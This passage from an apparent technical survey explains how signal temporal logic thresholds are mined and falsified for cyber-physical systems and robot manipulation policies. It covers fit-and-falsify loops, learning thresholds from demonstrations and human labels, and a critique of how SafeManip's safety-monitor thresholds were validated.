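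If a one-parameter template isn't monotone and the repair is inconvenient, checking a fine grid of values is often enough. For the two-second rule, 200 evaluations cover 0 to 2 m at 1 cm intervals, though a grid can miss a passing or failing range narrower than its spacing.

Asarin and colleagues also question whether the tightest value is still the natural choice without monotonicity. They suggest it may be safer to pick a value deep inside the validity domain, where small changes don't alter the verdict. Under the two-second rule, the knife run passes at exactly 0.60 m and 0.80 m but fails if either threshold changes by a millimetre in either direction. It also passes at 0.95 m, where the threshold can move 5 cm either way without changing the verdict.

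## Searching for the thresholds a robot policy can violate

A recorded run shows what a policy did once. If the person starts half a step further to the left, the same policy may carry the knife faster or closer to them and violate thresholds that every recorded run satisfies. To find the thresholds a policy can violate, a program has to search for new rollouts as well as new constants, by combining parameter fitting with falsification.

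For the knife rule, each rollout has a staircase and violates every pair of thresholds below it. A policy can violate a pair if at least one of its possible rollouts does. If $V_r(c)$ is the smallest speed limit that rollout $r$ satisfies at distance $c$, the boundary for the whole policy is

$$V^*(c) \;=\; \max_{r}\, V_r(c).$$

Recorded runs give only a lower estimate of $V^*$.

### Fit, falsify, repeat

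Jin and colleagues developed one search method in 2013 for car manufacturers, whose engineers often had no written requirements for old control software, or only vague ones such as "better fuel-efficiency". They wanted a program that could work out precise requirements from a simulation model. It runs in a loop:

1. Simulate the system with an ordinary input and keep the trace.
2. Find the tightest parameter values for which every trace so far satisfies the template.
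3. Put those values into the template and run a falsifier on the resulting formula.
4. If the falsifier finds a violation, add the new trace and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return the values.

With $c$ fixed at 0.50 m, the six-sample run satisfies the knife rule down to a speed limit of 0.22 m/s, so the first formula is the knife rule with $v = 0.22$. The falsifier then searches for a rollout in which the knife exceeds 0.22 m/s while a person is within 0.50 m. The second run from the earlier example, with the knife at a steady 0.33 m/s and the person as near as 0.45 m, would be one. The tightest limit that both runs satisfy is 0.33 m/s, so the falsifier next searches for a rollout that violates the rule with $v = 0.33$.

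Step 2 only rereads stored traces, so nearly all the simulations happen in step 3. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) divides the problem in the same way. To reduce the number of simulations, it uses active learning in the falsification step, choosing each new simulation based on earlier results.

Jin and colleagues used two falsifiers, the MATLAB toolbox S-TaLiRo and their own tool, Breach. Breach already did the parameter fitting, and they extended it to falsify formulas on models built in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating control systems. Breach describes the input with a few numbers and draws random starting points. From each point it runs Nelder–Mead, a minimisation method that doesn't use gradients, and it returns the lowest robustness it has found.

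### What the loop found in cars and engines

One template for the simulated automatic transmission required the car's speed and the engine's speed to stay below two unknown limits. The right answer was easy to check because both speeds reach their maximum at full throttle. In the extended version of the paper (2015), Jin and colleagues ran the loop with four set-ups, and it returned 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm every time. When one number described the input, the loop needed 120 simulations and under two minutes. With four numbers and ten random starting points, it needed 2,362 simulations and about 17 minutes.

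A second template gave much less consistent results. It required the transmission to stay in second gear for at least $\tau$ seconds after every shift into it. The tightest $\tau$ is therefore roughly the shortest stay the search has produced.

| Paper | Falsifier | Simulations | Mined $\tau$ (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | S-TaLiRo | 130 | 1.79 |
| 2013 | Breach, random sampling only | 1,015 | 0.102 |
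| 2015 | Breach, 5 starting points | 77 | 1.05 |
| 2015 | Breach, 100 starting points | 243 | 0.137 |
| 2015 | Breach, 1,000 starting points | 1,246 | 0.059 |

Every one of these searches ended because the falsifier could not find a violation. The 1.05 seconds from the first 2015 search was still about 18 times too long, and nothing in the table shows that 0.059 is the true minimum. (The two 2013 rows aren't a fair contest between the tools, since Jin and colleagues could not describe the inputs to S-TaLiRo in the same way.)

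Because a gear is a whole number, the robustness has long flat stretches, and the optimiser's success depends on how many random points it starts from. Jin and colleagues argue that a mined requirement is likely to be close to the true one because extensive simulation has failed to disprove it. That seems reasonable for top speed but too optimistic for gear changes. Robot rules built from true-or-false predicates such as "intact" would produce the same flat stretches.

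They also mined thresholds from a model of a fuel controller, which keeps the ratio of air to fuel near a reference value. The template had one threshold for how soon the ratio settles and another for how close to the reference it then stays. The ratio settled to within 0.005 of the reference after 1.405 s when the program tightened the error first, and to within 0.0075 after 1.244 s when it tightened the time first. Each search took just under an hour and stopped only after a final 1,000 simulations failed to find a violation.

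The most useful result came from an industrial model of an experimental diesel engine controller, with more than 4,000 Simulink blocks. The measured signal was the difference between the engine's intake air pressure and its target. For a template limiting the peak of this signal, the falsifier refuted seven candidates and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

Next they asked after what time $\tau$ the signal stays within some error $p$:

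$$\mathbf{G}_{[\tau,\infty)}\big(|x| < p\big).$$

The designers cared most about quick settling, so the program tightened $\tau$ first. After four rounds, $\tau$ had moved almost to the end of the simulation and the error was still larger than the designers would tolerate. The falsifier had found an input that kept the pressure oscillating. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. After they repaired and simplified the model, the oscillation did not reappear in 18 rounds of mining, which took about nine hours.

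An ordinary falsifier would have needed a formula specifying the oscillation's size, frequency and starting time before anyone knew the oscillation existed. Mining could also reveal unexpected behavior in a robot. SafeManip gives a released object five seconds to settle. If an evaluator mined that time limit instead of fixing it, and the mined value reached the end of the recording, the search would have found an object that never settles during the recording.

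### Searching for violated thresholds directly

Hoxha and colleagues start from the violations. They write $\Sigma$ for the system, $\theta$ for the list of unknown thresholds and $\Theta$ for their allowed ranges. The problem is to find the set

$$\Psi \;=\; \{\theta \in \Theta : \Sigma \text{ does not satisfy } \varphi[\theta]\},$$

which they call the parameter falsification domain. The system fails to satisfy a formula if even one of its traces violates it. For the knife rule, $\Psi$ is everything below $V^*$.

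Their method has no separate fitting step. One optimiser proposes the starting condition, the input and the thresholds together, and a single score has to reward it for finding violations of loose thresholds. The score includes a priority function $f(\theta)$, which the engineer chooses and which expresses how much each threshold matters. If raising the thresholds makes the formula easier to satisfy, the optimiser maximises

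$$f(\theta) + \begin{cases} \gamma - \rho & \text{if } \rho \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \rho < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness of the trace and $\gamma$ is a negative number large enough to put every satisfied formula below every violated one. If raising the thresholds makes the formula harder to satisfy, the optimiser minimises $f(\theta)$ instead, with a penalty of $\gamma + \rho$ and a positive $\gamma$.

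Suppose that $c$ is 0.70 m, $v$ can be anything from 0 to 2 m/s, $f(v) = v$ and $\gamma = -2$. The six-sample run then gets these scores:

| Proposed $v$ | Robustness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | +0.05 | −1.60 |

The highest violated limit gets the best score, which pushes the search up towards the boundary. A rollout that satisfies the 0.45 m/s limit by only 0.01 would score −1.56, slightly better than the six-sample run, so the optimiser also moves towards riskier rollouts until it finds a violation.

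The method requires all the thresholds to have the same polarity, but $c$ and $v$ have opposite ones. Replacing $c$ with $k = 1.5 - c$ makes the polarities match, since raising $k$ shrinks the zone in which a person counts as near. Hoxha and colleagues also rescale every threshold to run from 0 to 1 before exploring the boundary, so that an engine speed in the thousands doesn't outweigh a time in seconds.

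One optimisation returns one violated point. They give two algorithms for mapping the rest of the boundary, which is again a Pareto front:

- The first draws random weights for the thresholds, uses the weighted sum as the priority function and runs the optimiser. It marks the point it finds, and everything stricter, as violated. Then it draws new weights and repeats.
- The second starts at the strictest corner and searches along a fixed direction for the loosest violated point. With two thresholds, that point leaves two smaller regions to explore, and with $n$ thresholds up to $2^n - 2$. The algorithm continues from each until the points lie close together or the budget runs out.

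The second algorithm resembles the diagonal search on a recorded run but needs far more computation, because each point requires its own optimisation with many simulations. On the transmission model, the first point it found was 136 mph and 7,268 rpm, and the second was 143 mph and 4,425 rpm.

The thresholds found depend heavily on the choice of priority function. On the earlier 100 mph requirement, whose thresholds are a time and an engine speed, five priority functions gave five different points, ranging from 12.2 s and 6,000 rpm to 44.6 s and 3,598 rpm. Each point correctly describes what the car can do, and together they outline the trade-off between time and engine speed.

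Two smaller tests compared the optimiser with a grid of simulations. In the first, the engine had to stay at or below 4,500 rpm for the first $\theta$ seconds, and the goal was to find the smallest $\theta$ for which it could fail. The estimate from a grid of 3,000 simulations was about 2.8 s, and the optimiser found a smaller value, 2.45 s, with 500. In the second, the engine had to stay below that speed from $\theta$ seconds onwards, and the goal was to find the largest $\theta$ for which it could fail. The grid estimate was about 13.8 s, but the optimiser reached only 12.59 s with 250 simulations.

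Hoxha and colleagues then studied a powertrain model that Ford had published in 2002 as a challenge problem. The challenge was to determine whether the transmission could shift from second gear to first and straight back under constant driving conditions. S-TaLiRo had already found such a case, so the researchers asked how quickly the transmission could return to second gear. In about 300 tests, they found a return within 0.43 s, and their table of results from 1,000 tests lists 0.1 s.

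The largest example was a commercial model of a four-cylinder engine with 56 state variables. Twelve numbers described the throttle, the brakes and the slope of the road over 60 seconds. In 1,000 tests, which took about six hours, the optimiser found a drive in which the car left first gear 1.28 s after entering it from second. A separate search for limits on vehicle and engine speed returned 137.1 mph and 4,870 rpm.

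### What a violation proves

Because the templates are monotone, a rollout that violates one set of thresholds also violates every stricter set. The rollout shows that the policy can violate all of these sets, and later rollouts cannot change that.

For thresholds outside the falsification domain found so far, the search has found no violation, but one may still exist. No algorithm can decide this in general, so neither method can certify that the policy will never violate the thresholds on the safe side of the boundary. Jin and colleagues note that for some restricted mathematical models a failed search can amount to a proof, but these models do not include a neural network acting in a physics simulator. They also suggest running a formal verification tool as a last step, if such tools ever become able to handle general temporal logic.

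Hoxha and colleagues implemented the loop in S-TaLiRo too and compared it with their own method on the four-cylinder engine:

| | Direct search | Fit-and-falsify loop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 1,000 | 2,386 |
| Robustness calculations | 1,000 | 5,130 |
| Time | 5.6 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Car speed (mph) | 137.1 | 149.8 |
| Engine speed (rpm) | 4,870 | 4,883 |
| Status of the returned values | violated | unrefuted |

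They decline to say which answer is better, because the guarantees differ. This slightly understates the loop's result. The loop returns tight values, so it has stored a drive that came within a small tolerance of 149.8 mph. That drive also proves a violation, and at a higher speed than the direct search reached, though the loop needed more than twice as many simulations. An evaluator who uses the loop can therefore report both the thresholds that the stored traces certainly violate and the final candidate, which further simulations may refute.

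The direct search also lets the engineer fix the number of simulations in advance, and each simulation needs only one robustness calculation, however many thresholds there are. The engineer can weigh the thresholds against each other, whereas fitting them one at a time always favours whichever is fitted first.

### The knife rule on a simulated policy

Jin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their method should work on anything that can be simulated, and even on physical tests. To apply it to a manipulation policy, the evaluator has to decide what to vary, what to record and how many rollouts to run.

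The search could sensibly start by varying six numbers: two for the knife's position on the counter, two for a point on the person's path, one for their walking speed and one for when they set off. Varying more numbers would cover more situations but make violations harder to find. The range allowed for each number matters as much as how many numbers vary. If the person can run past the robot at 3 m/s, the search will use that speed, and the mined thresholds will test the robot's reactions much more strictly than if the person never walks faster than 1.6 m/s. The evaluator should report the ranges next to the result.

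At every step, the simulator should record the distance from the blade to the nearest part of the person, the blade's speed, and whether the robot is holding the knife. Distance and speed must be numbers rather than true-or-false labels so that the thresholds can vary later. Rollouts that pass are also worth keeping because they can violate stricter thresholds or a rule written later, such as the one with the calculated clearance.

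Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured how long this takes on a desktop computer with one graphics card. In the benchmark suite LIBERO, each step took about 16 milliseconds for the policy and 7 for the simulation. Extracting the state added about 3 milliseconds, and checking the formulas added half a millisecond. A rollout that reached the 520-step limit in their LIBERO example would take about 14 seconds, so 600 of them would take a little over two hours.

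Suppose that the evaluator spends 400 of those rollouts on the loop at $c = 0.50$ m. The result might look like this invented example, in which the first rollout is the six-sample run:

| Round | Candidate $v$ (m/s) | Rollouts tried | Fastest knife speed within 0.50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 112 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 248 | none above 0.44 |

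The evaluator now knows that this policy, in this simulator, can violate every rule with $c$ of at least 0.50 m and $v$ below 0.44 m/s, including the original rule with 0.70 m and 0.35 m/s. Whether the policy can exceed 0.44 m/s is open, and 248 failed attempts are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Jin and colleagues required 2,000 failed simulations on the repaired diesel model before accepting a value. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the 248 rollouts tested the rule. If nobody came within half a metre in 200 of them, only the other 48 tested it.

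The 248 failures don't give a probability either, because the optimiser chose those rollouts and each choice depended on the last. The remaining 200 rollouts could help estimate one if the evaluator fixes the candidate first and then draws their starting conditions at random. If none of them violates the candidate, the violation rate under those random conditions is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Rare violations could still exist, so it makes sense to use both the optimiser's search and random rollouts.

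A search at one distance gives little information about others. For instance, the BERT 2 limit applies within 10 cm, and a search at 50 cm isn't directed towards passes that close. The evaluator could instead run the loop at four distances with 100 rollouts each, or use random weights as in Hoxha and colleagues' first algorithm. Each stored rollout counts towards the whole staircase, whichever distance the search was targeting.

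Any program that proposes starting conditions and learns from their scores can serve as the falsifier. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use a language model. They give it the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier results and the moment that determined each robustness value, and it proposes the next input. On most of the benchmark formulas they tried, it needed fewer simulations than existing tools. In the knife search, a language model might use the meaning of the word "person" to propose early on that somebody walk past while the arm is moving fast. The guarantees stay the same, since the violation must still occur in the simulator.

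### Policies that act at random

Both methods assume that the same start and input always give the same trace, although Hoxha and colleagues point to other work that relaxes this assumption. Many learned policies don't meet it. A diffusion policy, for example, turns random noise into actions. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) describes how such a policy can behave in several distinct ways in the same situation. The policy might carry the knife behind the person in one rollout and in front of them in the next.

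If the knife moved at 0.44 m/s within half a metre of somebody, the policy can produce that violation, even if it rarely does.

Variation between rollouts harms the search itself more. An optimiser compares scores to choose which starting position to test next, but the same position may score 0.05 on one rollout and 0.12 on the next. A search that finds no violation is also weaker evidence that none exists. If a starting position leads to a violation in one rollout out of 20, a single rollout will miss it 95% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 400 rollouts, the evaluator could test only six positions that thoroughly.

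If the noise can in principle produce any motion, however rarely, the policy can violate almost any threshold, so the falsification domain covers nearly all of them. It is then more useful to measure how often the policy violates each threshold, which requires a violation curve.

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed during the search. This makes the policy repeatable, so both methods apply, but the results cover only one sequence of random draws, and a deployed robot will make others. The evaluator can partly compensate by rerunning the ten worst starting conditions from the search with 20 new seeds each. Those 200 rollouts go into the same collection of traces, and any of them may raise the staircase. Treating the seed as another number for the optimiser to adjust works badly, because consecutive seeds produce draws no more alike than those from any other two seeds.

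Exact replay is possible in at least some set-ups. Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran 36 LIBERO tasks three times each and got identical actions and simulator states. They also reran 47 successful rollouts of one VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and each reproduced the recorded states exactly up to the moment of success. Running a few starting conditions twice with the same seed is a quick way to check this before a search.

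### Few uses on learned robots so far

Nobody appears to have published a run of either method on a learned manipulation policy in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, who also worked on the original loop. A vision-language model writes PSTL templates from a video of a task but isn't allowed to choose any numbers. A program then fits the thresholds and time bounds to 70% of a set of successful robot runs, tests the formulas on the other 30%, and discards those that fail. The remaining formulas serve as rewards for training. *Video2STL* does the fitting half of the loop but has no falsifier, so its thresholds describe how successful runs went, not what the robot could be made to do.

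Other recent work uses temporal logic on robots without mining. Zoellner and colleagues steer a diffusion policy towards satisfying a given formula while it acts, which cut violations from over 80% to 4% on a can-moving task.

Part of the reason may be practical. Breach and S-TaLiRo were developed around Simulink models of cars and engines, and until recently evaluators often had to write code to extract signals from a robot simulator. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool now extracts signals from nine simulation environments and benchmarks.

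Mining would have suited one of their own experiments. Their first rule limited the contact force on a robot to 140 newtons while it turned on a stove and put a pot on it. Of 99 successful rollouts, 89 broke the limit, always while a finger was pressing the stove button. Many of these were brief rises, so they wrote a second rule by hand. It allowed up to 280 newtons as long as the force fell below 140 again within half a second, and 27 of the 99 rollouts violated it. If they had left the peak force and the half-second as parameters, mining could have used the existing force traces to find every pair of values for which all 99 rollouts satisfy the rule, without new simulations. A falsifier could then have searched for a rollout in which the robot pressed the button harder.

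## Learning thresholds from demonstrations and human judgements

Mining a policy's behaviour might show that it can carry a knife at 0.44 m/s within half a metre of someone, but a household still needs a standard for deciding whether to allow that. Researchers have tried to find such standards by mining trusted demonstrations or runs that people have labelled good or bad. This can narrow the range of sensible thresholds a lot, but the result depends on the demonstrators' habits and the labellers' standards, which may have little to do with harm.

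### The tightest limit that every demonstration satisfies

The simplest method takes the tightest thresholds that every demonstration satisfies. A demonstration is usually a run in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Suppose that, with $c$ at 0.70 m, the tightest speed limit is between 0.20 and 0.30 m/s for each of nine knife demonstrations and 0.55 m/s for a tenth, in which the operator was in a hurry. The mined limit is then 0.55 m/s, and the nine careful runs have no effect on it.

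Overly cautious demonstrations cause the opposite problem, a limit that is too strict. Remote control is awkward, so operators may move the robot slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. If the highest demonstrated speed near a person is 0.15 m/s, the mined limit is 0.15 m/s, and a policy that moves at 0.20 m/s violates it even though no one has judged that speed dangerous.

The limit also depends on the number of demonstrations, because adding one can raise the maximum but never lower it. If all the runs come from the same operator under the same conditions, a new run exceeds a limit mined from $n$ earlier ones with probability of about $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to be the fastest. With 20 demonstrations, that is about 5%. This guarantee is useful for judging how typical a run is, but a typical run can still be dangerous.

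Atasever and colleagues, whose program fits thresholds to successful robot runs, reduce the influence of extreme samples by setting upper limits at a high percentile, such as the 95th. They then keep a formula only if roughly nine in ten held-out runs satisfy it. In a cube-pushing task, all seven formulas passed. A percentile protects against one careless run in a large collection, but it also excludes the top few per cent when every run was safe, and it does not correct for runs that were more cautious than necessary.

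One task shows how a fitted threshold can be plainly wrong. The robot had to stand a tall peg on its end and leave it standing. The program fitted the tolerance for "upright" to successful runs and got 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over at 11.8 degrees. A peg leaning at 14 degrees therefore counted as upright but fell when the robot released it. The trained policy met the benchmark's success condition at some point in 59% of episodes, but at the end of only 5%. For a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward, which lets the robot keep holding the peg, the figures were 98% and 47%.

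Geometry gives the right limit here. A uniform peg of width $w$ and height $h$ topples once it leans by more than $\arctan(w/h)$, regardless of what happened in the demonstrations. The 11.8-degree limit is justified because the peg starts to topple there, whereas 15.9 degrees only summarises angles that occurred in successful runs, perhaps while a gripper was still holding the peg. The clearance formula for factory robots is also justified by calculating where harm begins, but most thresholds in a household rule are not based on such a calculation.

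### Recovering a rule that the researchers already know

Demonstrations rarely come with a true rule to check the learned one against, so Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, wrote the true rules themselves. They gave their program demonstrations that obeyed each rule, 20 for the navigation tasks and 100 for the others, and tested whether it could recover both the formula and its thresholds.

The program alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible under the rule found so far. It then runs a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines formulas, to find a rule that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the policies' runs as possible violate. These runs serve as the bad examples, so nobody has to collect bad examples separately.

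The table gives one learned rule for each task. The last column is the share of 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned rule but violated the true one.

| Rule | True thresholds | Learned thresholds | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 0.2, 0.25, 0.08 | 0.205, 0.267, 0.081 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.061, 0.049, 0.041 | 18.5% |
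| Press firmly between two points, and not before | forces of 1.6 and 0.05 | 1.661 and 0.062 | 0% |
| Keep a peg in contact while inserting it | 34.88°, 4.217°, 0.0053, 0.0072 | 34.68°, 0.241°, 0.0055, 0.0072 | 11.2% |

Most of the thresholds are very close to the true values. The distances from red and blue came out slightly too strict, probably because demonstrations that respect a clearance usually leave a little extra. But accurate thresholds are not enough to make a formula correct. In the second rule they are all within 3% of the true values, yet almost a fifth of the runs wrongly passed because the learned formula arranges its "until" operators differently and has loopholes. For instance, a run that starts inside the red region satisfies it at once, without going to green or blue.

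The experiment also assumes flawless demonstrations. Cho and colleagues give a score of zero to any rule that even one demonstration violates, so a single careless run would eliminate the correct rule. Overly cautious demonstrations would also mislead the program. If a policy could earn more reward by moving faster than any demonstration does, the program can attribute the difference to a speed limit, even if the operator was only being cautious. The method works best when demonstrators go right up to the true rule's limit without exceeding it, which is hard for people steering a robot around a kitchen.

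### Separating good runs from bad

If runs are labelled good or bad, a program can look for thresholds that the good runs satisfy and the bad runs violate. Suppose a household watches eight knife runs and judges four acceptable and four unacceptable. With $c$ at 0.70 m, the lowest speed limits that the four acceptable runs satisfy are 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.36 m/s. For the unacceptable runs, they are 0.33, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.58 m/s.

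| Speed limit $v$ (m/s) | Unacceptable runs that pass | Acceptable runs that fail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to just under 0.29 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.29 to just under 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 to just under 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.36 to just under 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 to just under 0.47 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two separate ranges of speed limits tie for the fewest errors. A limit of 0.30 m/s stops one harmless run, and a limit of 0.38 m/s lets one dangerous run through. Choosing between them depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, which can't be determined from the labels. Even within a single range, limits such as 0.30 and 0.32 m/s fit the data equally well.

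Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol handle this trade-off by letting the user cap false alarms. Their program then finds the thresholds that flag the most truly bad moments without exceeding the cap. In the knife example, applying this to whole runs would give a limit between 0.36 and 0.40 m/s with a cap of zero, and between 0.29 and 0.33 m/s with a cap of one. The program changes one threshold by one step at a time, so with two thresholds and 100 candidate values for each, it needs at most about 200 evaluations instead of the 10,000 it would take to try every pair.

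Labels can themselves depend on thresholds. Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol simulated the same aircraft flight with and without gusts, and labelled a moment as disturbed if the aircraft's pitch differed by more than 0.06 between the two. This rule labelled 477 of 3,000 moments as disturbed. A program can learn to reproduce such labels very well, but a person still chose the 0.06. People who label runs by eye probably apply limits too, and may not be able to say what those limits are.

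Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, also search for the template. Their program tries PSTL formulas in order of length, starting with single comparisons. For each formula, it finds points on the boundary of the validity domain for one class of traces, so that all of those traces satisfy the formula. It then counts how many traces of the other class satisfy it. The program stops at the first formula with an overall error rate below 10%.

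They tested this on force and torque recordings from an assembly robot, with 15 samples per recording. One set contained 21 normal transfers of a part and 17 collisions. The program separated them with the rule that the force along one axis is always below 2, which misclassified one of the 38 recordings, an error rate of 0.026. In a second set, with 44 normal recordings and 26 collisions, a similar rule made no errors. Earlier methods that used many more features had reached accuracies of 68% and 77% on this data.

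Those are good results for such short formulas, but 38 traces are few for a program that can choose among many formulas. For a simulated train, Mohammadinejad and colleagues trained on half of the 200 traces and tested on the rest, with errors of 5% in training and 4% in testing. They report no such test for the robot. The robot labels also record whether a collision happened, not whether it did damage. The learned force limit may therefore help detect collisions, but a limit on how hard a robot may press against a person would need different labels.

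If all the acceptable runs must pass, the program would set the speed limit for the eight knife runs at 0.36 m/s. This lets through one unacceptable run out of eight, an error of 12.5%, so the program would reject the template and try others. That could be the right response. The household may have disliked the run at 0.33 m/s because the blade was pointing at someone, in which case no speed limit will reproduce its judgement.

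People often find it easier to say which of two runs is safer than to say whether a single run is safe, but comparisons only rank the runs. If everyone prefers a run at 0.22 m/s to one at 0.40 m/s, and the run at 0.40 m/s to one at 0.60 m/s, the ranking is compatible with any speed limit, so someone still has to decide which of the ranked runs are acceptable.

### Grouping runs without labels

Labelling thousands of runs takes a long time, so people can instead judge groups of similar runs that a program has put together automatically. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares runs by their whole boundaries, which are the staircases in the case of the knife rule. The program finds the distance from every point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance between the two runs.

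We can compare the six-sample knife run with the steady 0.33 m/s knife run by rescaling $c$ from 0–1.5 m and $v$ from 0–1 m/s to the range 0–1. If distance means the larger of the two coordinate differences, as in Vazquez-Chanlatte's calculations, the Hausdorff distance is 0.27. It comes entirely from the difference in top speed, 0.60 versus 0.33 m/s, and the first run reached its top speed when the person was 1.20 m away. An evaluator who cares about close passes should therefore restrict the range of $c$ before comparing runs, which is again a choice about what matters.

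Vazquez-Chanlatte tried the method on 5,979 recordings of car speeds from a Los Angeles freeway, looking for cars that slowed down into traffic. The template was "from time $\tau$ onwards, the speed is always below $h$". A quick first grouping, which used only two points on each boundary, grouped an idealised slow-down with 765 recordings. Vazquez-Chanlatte counted the 390 of these within a Hausdorff distance of 0.3 from the ideal as slow-downs. The method needed no labels, but a person had to choose the ideal slow-down and pick the 0.3 cutoff after looking at the distances.

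The largest group of demonstrations does not necessarily show the desired behaviour. In an earlier study, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues grouped runs of a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle, using controllers written by students. Most runs fell into a group that never got past the obstacle, because students could submit unlimited attempts and most attempts failed. A program that treated the most common behaviour as normal would therefore have learned its thresholds from failed runs. Two other groups got past the obstacle, one barely in time and one with a comfortable margin.

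### Checking SafeManip's verdicts against people

Huang and colleagues set SafeManip's threshold constants mostly by judgement. They then used human data to test whether the resulting verdicts made sense, rather than to learn the thresholds.

They first ran the monitor on successful human demonstrations, where it should flag little. The table shows the share of instances the monitor flagged, where an instance is one rule applied to one run.

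| | Human demonstrations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO | 0.10% | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues call this a gap of one to two orders of magnitude, but the ratios are nine and eight, slightly less than one order. The gap is still reassuring, because if the monitor raises false alarms as often on policies as on demonstrations, false alarms can account for at most about one in nine of the policies' violations on RoboCasa365.

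That assumption may not hold. Every demonstration succeeded, while the policy runs include failures in which the robot repeatedly grasps at things and bumps into them. Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. Some of the gap therefore reflects the difference between success and failure, and the monitor may also make more mistakes when a run is messy.

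A human reviewer then audited all 81 violations in the demonstrations, 73 from RoboCasa365 and 8 from LIBERO, along with 19 instances that had passed. A web viewer played the original video beside a reconstruction from the simulator's recorded state, with timelines of the monitor's verdict and the predicates behind it. The reviewer could confirm a verdict, dispute it, or mark it as unsure or unverifiable, and confirmed all 100.

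This is strong evidence that the monitor's alarms on demonstrations match its rules, since the audit covered every alarm rather than a sample. However, the reviewer could see the monitor's verdict and the reasons for it, which makes agreement more likely. Confirming that a gripper touched a cupboard for more than a second also doesn't establish that the touch was dangerous.

The audit gives much weaker evidence about missed violations. Even if the 19 passes were a random sample, a monitor that wrongly passed 15% of such instances would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 19 right. That error rate is about 20 times the violation rate the monitor reported for the RoboCasa365 demonstrations. None of the 100 audited instances came from a policy.

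### Changing one threshold at a time

Huang and colleagues also varied each of seven thresholds while keeping the others fixed. For each value, they measured agreement with the 100 confirmed verdicts and counted how many of 6,680 instances changed verdict. For six of the thresholds, agreement stayed at 100% and no verdict changed at any value they tried.

The exception was the tolerance for forbidden contact, where agreement was 100% at every value up to the chosen 20 frames, or one second, and fell to 75% at 40 frames and above. Huang and colleagues conclude that the human judgements support 20 frames, because it lies at the edge of the range with full agreement.

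That edge is partly due to how the audit worked. The audit contains every violation found at a tolerance of 20 frames, and raising the tolerance can only turn violations into passes, so agreement drops as soon as any of them becomes a pass. If the original tolerance had been 10 frames, the reviewer would also have seen contacts lasting 11 to 20 frames, and the edge would have been at 10 if the reviewer had confirmed those too.

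Lowering the tolerance can only add violations, and just 19 audited passes could show that the added violations were mistakes. The audit is therefore evidence against a tolerance of two seconds, but it can't show whether one second is better than half a second. In a more informative test, people would see contacts of many durations, without the monitor's verdict, and judge which ones a robot should avoid.

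If Huang and colleagues had mined the tolerance from their demonstrations, it would have allowed contacts that the reviewer confirmed as violations. Some forbidden contacts lasted longer than 20 frames, so the tightest tolerance that every demonstration satisfies is longer than one second.

Huang and colleagues claim only that the values of the other six thresholds do not matter "on these corpora". The corpora appear to be the human demonstrations, since the sweep uses the verdicts from their audit. The sweep probably didn't cover all the demonstrations, because 81 violations at the published rates would imply roughly 18,000 instances.

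People tend to put objects down firmly. An object that comes to rest within half a second passes whether the timeout is three seconds or eight, so demonstrations like this can't show whether the choice of timeout matters. A policy that lets go of a can too early may leave it rolling for six seconds, which fails with a three-second timeout but passes with an eight-second one.

Changing one threshold at a time can also miss combined effects, as the six-sample knife run shows. The run passes at $c = 0.70$ m and $v = 0.45$ m/s, and still passes if only $c$ rises to 0.90 m or only $v$ falls to 0.42 m/s. It fails with both changes, because the sample at 0.80 m then counts as near and its speed of 0.45 m/s exceeds the new limit. A one-at-a-time sweep over these values would show no effect from either threshold. Similarly, a stricter speed limit for "settled" might be harmless with a five-second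 timeout but not with a three-second one.

The sweep covered seven of the 27 constants in SafeManip's table. Testing every combination of those seven would be slow, since five values each would give 78,125 combinations. Varying the thresholds in pairs would add only 336 combinations to the one-at-a-time sweep, and it would catch effects like the one in the knife run. Huang and colleagues could run this pairwise sweep on their recorded policy rollouts (2,500 per policy on RoboCasa365) without repeating any simulations. The human judgements would take more work, because someone would first have to audit a sample of the policies' violations and passes.

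## How the choice of constant changes falsification results

Loosening a limit makes violations harder to find. The same falsifier, run on the same system, may find a violation in every run at one limit and in none at a slightly looser one. Isolating this effect requires comparing results where only the constant differs. A yearly competition for falsification tools provides one such case.

### One controller, two tolerances

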